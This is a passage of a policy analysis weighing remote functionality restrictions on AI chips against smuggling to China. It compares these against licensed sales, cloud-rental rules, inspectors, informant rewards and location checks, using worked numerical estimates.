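A functionality restriction would make every lawful chip depend on an outside response. This would be a considerable drawback, so the restriction would have to deny China a good deal of computing power to be justified. How much it could deny depends partly on how many smuggled chips contain the mechanism, and for several years a large share would not.

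### How much of the smuggled stock could it reach?

Suppose smugglers have already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of chips without the mechanism into China, matching Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. Suppose every chip smuggled from now on has the mechanism, and 300,000 H100-equivalents arrive each year. That yearly figure is only an assumption. The nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's documented cases are a cumulative total through the end of 2025.

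| Years after the mechanism appears | Without the mechanism | With the mechanism | Largest share a restriction could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 300,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 660,000 | 600,000 | 48% |
| 3 | 660,000 | 900,000 | 58% |
| 5 | 660,000 | 1.5 million | 69% |

After two years, a restriction could therefore affect at most 48% of the smuggled computing power, even if officials identified every new chip and nobody removed the mechanism. The older chips would run as before. The share would be 67% at the low end of Epoch AI's range (290,000) and 27% at the high end (1.6 million).

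The timing in the example is optimistic, because no AI chip on sale appears to have such a mechanism. If smuggling continued at 300,000 a year through 2026 and 2027, and the mechanism appeared at the start of 2028, about 1.26 million H100-equivalents would lack it, and the share with it two years later would be 32%. But old chips also fail. If a tenth of the original 660,000 stopped working each year, the two-year share in the first example would rise from 48% to 53%.

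Officials would also miss many diverted chips. If they identified a quarter of the 600,000 new arrivals, for example, they could restrict 150,000, or 12% of the smuggled stock. If the holders removed the mechanism from half of those, 75,000 would stay restricted, or 6%. An attack that worked on every chip would bring the number close to zero. Offline licensing might restrict more than a quarter of the new arrivals, because smugglers' customers would have to keep obtaining licences even if nobody had noticed the diversion, and some would fail to get them.

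Smuggled chips also provide only about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate, which implies a national total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. If China added only the 600,000 new smuggled H100-equivalents, they would make up 23% of the new total. Adding chips made in China and licensed imports would lower that share.

### Would smugglers' customers pay less?

A restriction could also reduce smuggling without slowing any chips, if buyers pay less for chips that might stop working. Suppose a smuggled chip costs $20,000 to buy and deliver, and a buyer who expects to use it for three years would pay $30,000. If the buyer sees a 20% chance that the chip will become nearly useless after six months, its expected use falls from 36 months to 30. The buyer would then pay about $25,000, and the smuggler's profit would fall from $10,000 to $5,000. At a 40% chance, expected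 use falls to 24 months and the price falls to $20,000, which leaves the smuggler no profit.

These prices are invented, though the gap between them is at the low end of reported grey-market markups. The calculation also treats every month of use as equally valuable. A company racing to train a model might care most about the first six months and so accept a smaller discount.

The discount on a smuggled chip could be no larger than the cost of getting around the restriction. If a workshop could reliably unlock a chip worth $30,000 to the buyer for $2,000, the buyer could still pay up to $28,000 for it, even if officials restricted it. Deterrence would therefore be strongest in the first months after a new chip went on sale, before anyone knew whether the licence check could be bypassed. Brokers would soon hear about any bypass that worked.

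If deterrence did cut arrivals from 300,000 to 200,000 a year, China would have 200,000 fewer smuggled H100-equivalents after two years, a larger effect than restricting 150,000 of them. Officials would not have to find those chips or risk shutting down the wrong ones. But the deterrent effect can't be tested against market prices, because no smuggled AI chip carries the risk of being remotely restricted yet. Presumably, some buyers would pay more for older chips without the mechanism, and others would try to rent computing power.

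### Rented computing

A Chinese company can get computing power by renting chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the US tightened controls on China. Data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers who could not buy the best chips themselves.

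Whether this was legal is now in dispute. A BIS rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting counted. BIS now says that it did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority. A cloud company would therefore have some basis for challenging the November 2026 rule.

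The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies already above that limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers using the chips to train models for Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reports that it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

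Customers might avoid the threshold by splitting their work across data centres. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, it would have 7,000 without exceeding the limit at any one. The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, but someone has to discover the sharing. Some experts consulted for *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran's 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, said that if a job can be split across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, which would bring many more lawful customers under scrutiny.

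A functionality restriction would add little here. The chips would pass a licence check because they are where they should be and belong to the company that bought them. If the issuer learned about a forbidden customer, it could refuse new licences, but that would slow down the data centre's other customers too. The cloud company can instead close that customer's account. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers already measure each customer's use and can cut off access immediately.

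Some cloud companies will need persuading to do so. In November, Nvidia reportedly required foreign providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That would still let a provider earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers.

Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting could push some companies towards smuggling, and a restriction on smuggled chips could likewise push them towards renting. If the November rule makes renting harder, more of China's demand may shift to smuggled chips, which would make a functionality restriction more valuable.

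### Licensed sales

The US government has also approved direct sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips there case by case, instead of normally refusing them (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November. The companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), rounds this to 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for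 the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100. If each approved chip counted as one H100-equivalent, the approvals would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025 by about a third. But none of the chips had arrived by May, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been very few shipments, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals therefore indicate how much computing power Washington was willing to let China buy, but are a poor measure of how much China received.

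A restriction aimed at smuggled chips would not affect these chips, since their buyers have permission. But it could help if a buyer broke the terms, which forbid reselling the chips or letting unauthorized outsiders use them remotely. Tang and Tran say that such terms are hard to audit once the chips are in China. Some buyers may also not be what they claim. Freedom Bunker reports that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman calls fronts for smuggling. It also reports that New York Times reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses. If BIS learned something like that after delivery, an operating licence would let it stop the chips from running, whereas an ordinary H200 would keep running.

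The restriction's value also depends on which chips the United States lets China buy, and how many. Slowing 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would achieve little if China lawfully bought several times as many. It would achieve more if licensed sales stayed close to zero, or if smugglers were supplying newer chips, such as the B200, that the licenses did not cover.

### China's inquiry into the H20

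The best-documented reaction to a suspected kill switch came from China. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration again allowed sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, officials cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied the allegations.

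China later limited H20 imports, but it is hard to tell how much the security accusation contributed. Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China's policies seek technological self-reliance and restrict foreign firms' market access as Chinese firms catch up. Tang and Tran describe similar pressure on the H200. China has reportedly approved some imports only for companies that also buy a minimum amount of domestic chips, and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Given these aims, Beijing might have found another reason to limit the H20.

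Nvidia and AMD applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China between five and ten months after the summons, which suggests that the accusation did not destroy demand. But applications are not orders, and the demand may partly reflect that the H200 is a much better chip than the H20, roughly six times as powerful by the estimate Tang and Tran cite. Nvidia had also denied having a kill switch, and buyers might react much worse to a chip that openly contained one.

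Remote restrictions are partly meant to make Chinese buyers distrust smuggled chips, because distrust would lower what they pay. That distrust would hurt the United States only if it also affected chips that Washington wants to sell. Some people want those sales because they hope Chinese developers will keep relying on American technology. Tang and Tran doubt that the H200 policy is achieving this, but they also warn that each added layer of monitoring may shorten how long American companies have influence over China's AI industry.

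### Would allied buyers turn to rivals?

Losing customers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East would be a clearer cost. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the 2024 RAND and CNAS proposals in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. He argues that the mechanisms would raise the price of American chips, add nothing that customers want, and make both foreign and American owners worry that the US government could shut down their clusters. He points out that Washington objects to Chinese-made port cranes and connected cars because China might be able to disable them remotely, so it should expect allies to feel the same way about American chips.

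CSIS makes a similar argument about location checks, which interfere with the owner much less. It expects customers to look for suppliers they consider neutral, and thinks chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit even if their products were no better. Its main example is the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered buying or decided not to buy, partly because of American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced these decisions, so the example does not show how much the software mattered.

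The F-35 is evidence that allies can reconsider a large purchase over dependence on the United States, but they had other fighters to choose from. Buyers of AI chips have fewer good options. AMD, like Nvidia, is an American company, so the same rules would cover both. The Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Much of that output would presumably go to customers in China.

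A shortage of alternatives to American chips would limit lost sales for the next few years, but governments could still pay to develop alternatives that might be ready in ten years. Customers could also respond in ways that do not appear in sales figures at first, such as keeping old chips longer or using American chips only for less important work.

A small loss of sales would hurt American chip companies more than the cost of engineering the mechanism. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and projects more than $700 million for chips made with the newest manufacturing processes. If the mechanism added 5% to the cost of a $700 million design, the added cost would be $35 million, or $35 a chip over a million chips. If foreign buyers outside China spend $50 billion a year on the affected chips and 1% of that goes to rivals, American companies would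 lose $1 billion of revenue over two years.

| H100-equivalents restricted after two years | Lost sales per H100-equivalent, if 1% of buyers' spending moves | If 5% moves |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (all new arrivals) | $1,700 | $8,300 |
| 150,000 (a quarter identified) | $6,700 | $33,000 |
| 75,000 (half of those unlocked) | $13,000 | $67,000 |

The $50 billion and both percentages are assumptions, and the losses shown are in revenue, which overstates lost profit. The table still gives a rough idea of how effective the restriction would have to be to justify its costs. If officials identified a quarter of the new chips and 5% of spending moved away from American companies, those companies would lose about $33,000 in revenue for each H100-equivalent restricted. That is roughly twice the $15,000 to $18,000 price implied by the two largest smuggling cases. The US government might accept that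 loss or a larger one if it believed that each chip might help to build a dangerous weapon, but the loss would be hard to justify if the government was also allowing similar chips to be sold to China.

### Freer exports in return

Supporters reply that the mechanism could also help honest buyers, because the US government could allow more exports if it knew it could act against diversion later. Burga's proposal for conditional exports takes this approach, and CSIS wants trusted companies that volunteer for verification to get American chips under simpler conditions.

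The offer became more valuable in November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia and four other countries. Licensing can be slow. Freedom Bunker reports that Nvidia told The Hill the reviews of its sales to China took more than half a year. An application from Malaysia should raise fewer questions, however.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 chips, and accepting an operating licence would get them delivered 90 days sooner. The company would gain 900,000 chip-days of computing. Suppose also that every year there is a 1% chance that a mistake or outage stops all its chips for 30 days. The company would lose an average of 3,000 chip-days a year, so on these numbers it should accept the licence.

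The average leaves out a foreign government's biggest worry, that Washington might deliberately refuse licences during a dispute. That may be unlikely in any one year, but it could stop every chip in the country at once and for much longer than 30 days. A private cloud company might accept the risk in return for faster delivery, while a defence ministry might refuse almost whatever the incentive. Each could decide for itself if the mechanism were optional, but if it were compulsory for all exports, reluctant buyers would have to accept it or buy chips elsewhere.

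Some customers already accept monitoring. Lambda, an American cloud company, has praised Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software for giving early warning of failures across its chips, according to Converge Digest. But the software cannot stop a chip from working, so its popularity is weak evidence that buyers would accept a licence that could.

BIS might also offer most of the same benefit in return for location checks alone. The experts Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to exports for overseas data centres, such as approved locations, screened users and regular audits. A functionality restriction would justify faster approval only if BIS would still be too worried to approve the sale under those conditions.

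### Inspectors, informants and location checks

BIS could spend more on finding diverted chips instead. In January 2026, Congress was about to give the agency $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). If an inspector posted abroad cost $400,000 a year, 100 more would cost $40 million a year, or 17% of that budget. CSIS recommends placing staff in countries that smugglers ship chips through, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and sharing more data with local customs officials.

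Inspectors can check any model of chip, including those already sold, and can start as soon as BIS has hired and trained them. They can't go where the local government won't let them, and they can't slow a chip that has reached China.

More staff would not fix every enforcement failure. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. If officials hesitate to act against a large customer of an American company, they may also hesitate to stop renewing its operating licences.

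Rewards for informants would cost taxpayers very little. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that BIS collects from their tips. BIS would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of enactment and investigate credible reports within 60 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The sponsor's office counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. BIS can fine an offender up to twice the value of a transaction, so an informant who reports a $100 million deal could in principle earn $20 million to $60 million.

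A large smuggling scheme needs warehouse workers, drivers and clerks, and the reward gives them a strong incentive to report it. But BIS can pay the reward only after it collects the fine, which may be impossible if the smuggler is a shell company with no assets. A good tip can expose a scheme that fooled inspectors, but BIS can't count on getting one.

Location checks fall between these measures and a functionality restriction. Tang and Tran's experts valued them mainly for deciding which chips to investigate first, since checks accurate to within a few hundred miles can still identify chips that have stopped responding or are in the wrong country.

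| Measure | Cost | Speed | Reach | What it can do to a chip already in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspectors | About $40 million a year for 100, at the assumed salary and expenses | Months | Any model, in countries that allow visits | Nothing |
| Rewards for informants | Mostly paid from fines | Four months from enactment to open the reporting site | Any model, on routes that an insider reveals | Nothing directly |
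| Location checks alone | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, plus investigations | Already running on some chips | Chips that can sign an answer and have a connection | Note that it is missing |
| Functionality restriction | Design work, a licensing office and possibly large lost sales | About a year at best for firmware, several years for hardened chips | New chips, unless holders of old ones install an update | Slow or stop it, if officials identify it and nobody removes the mechanism |

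Only a functionality restriction could take computing power away from a smuggler's customer in China. The other three measures can prevent later shipments and help prosecutors, and they could do much of that before a restriction was ready. If a restriction drove away even 1% of foreign spending, it would cost far more than the other measures.

Better inspections, tips and location data would also affect how well a restriction worked. If they raised the share of diverted chips that officials identified from a quarter to a half, a restriction could reach 300,000 H100-equivalents after two years in the example above, instead of 150,000. But if they also halved smuggling, only 300,000 new H100-equivalents would have arrived, and the restriction would again reach 150,000.
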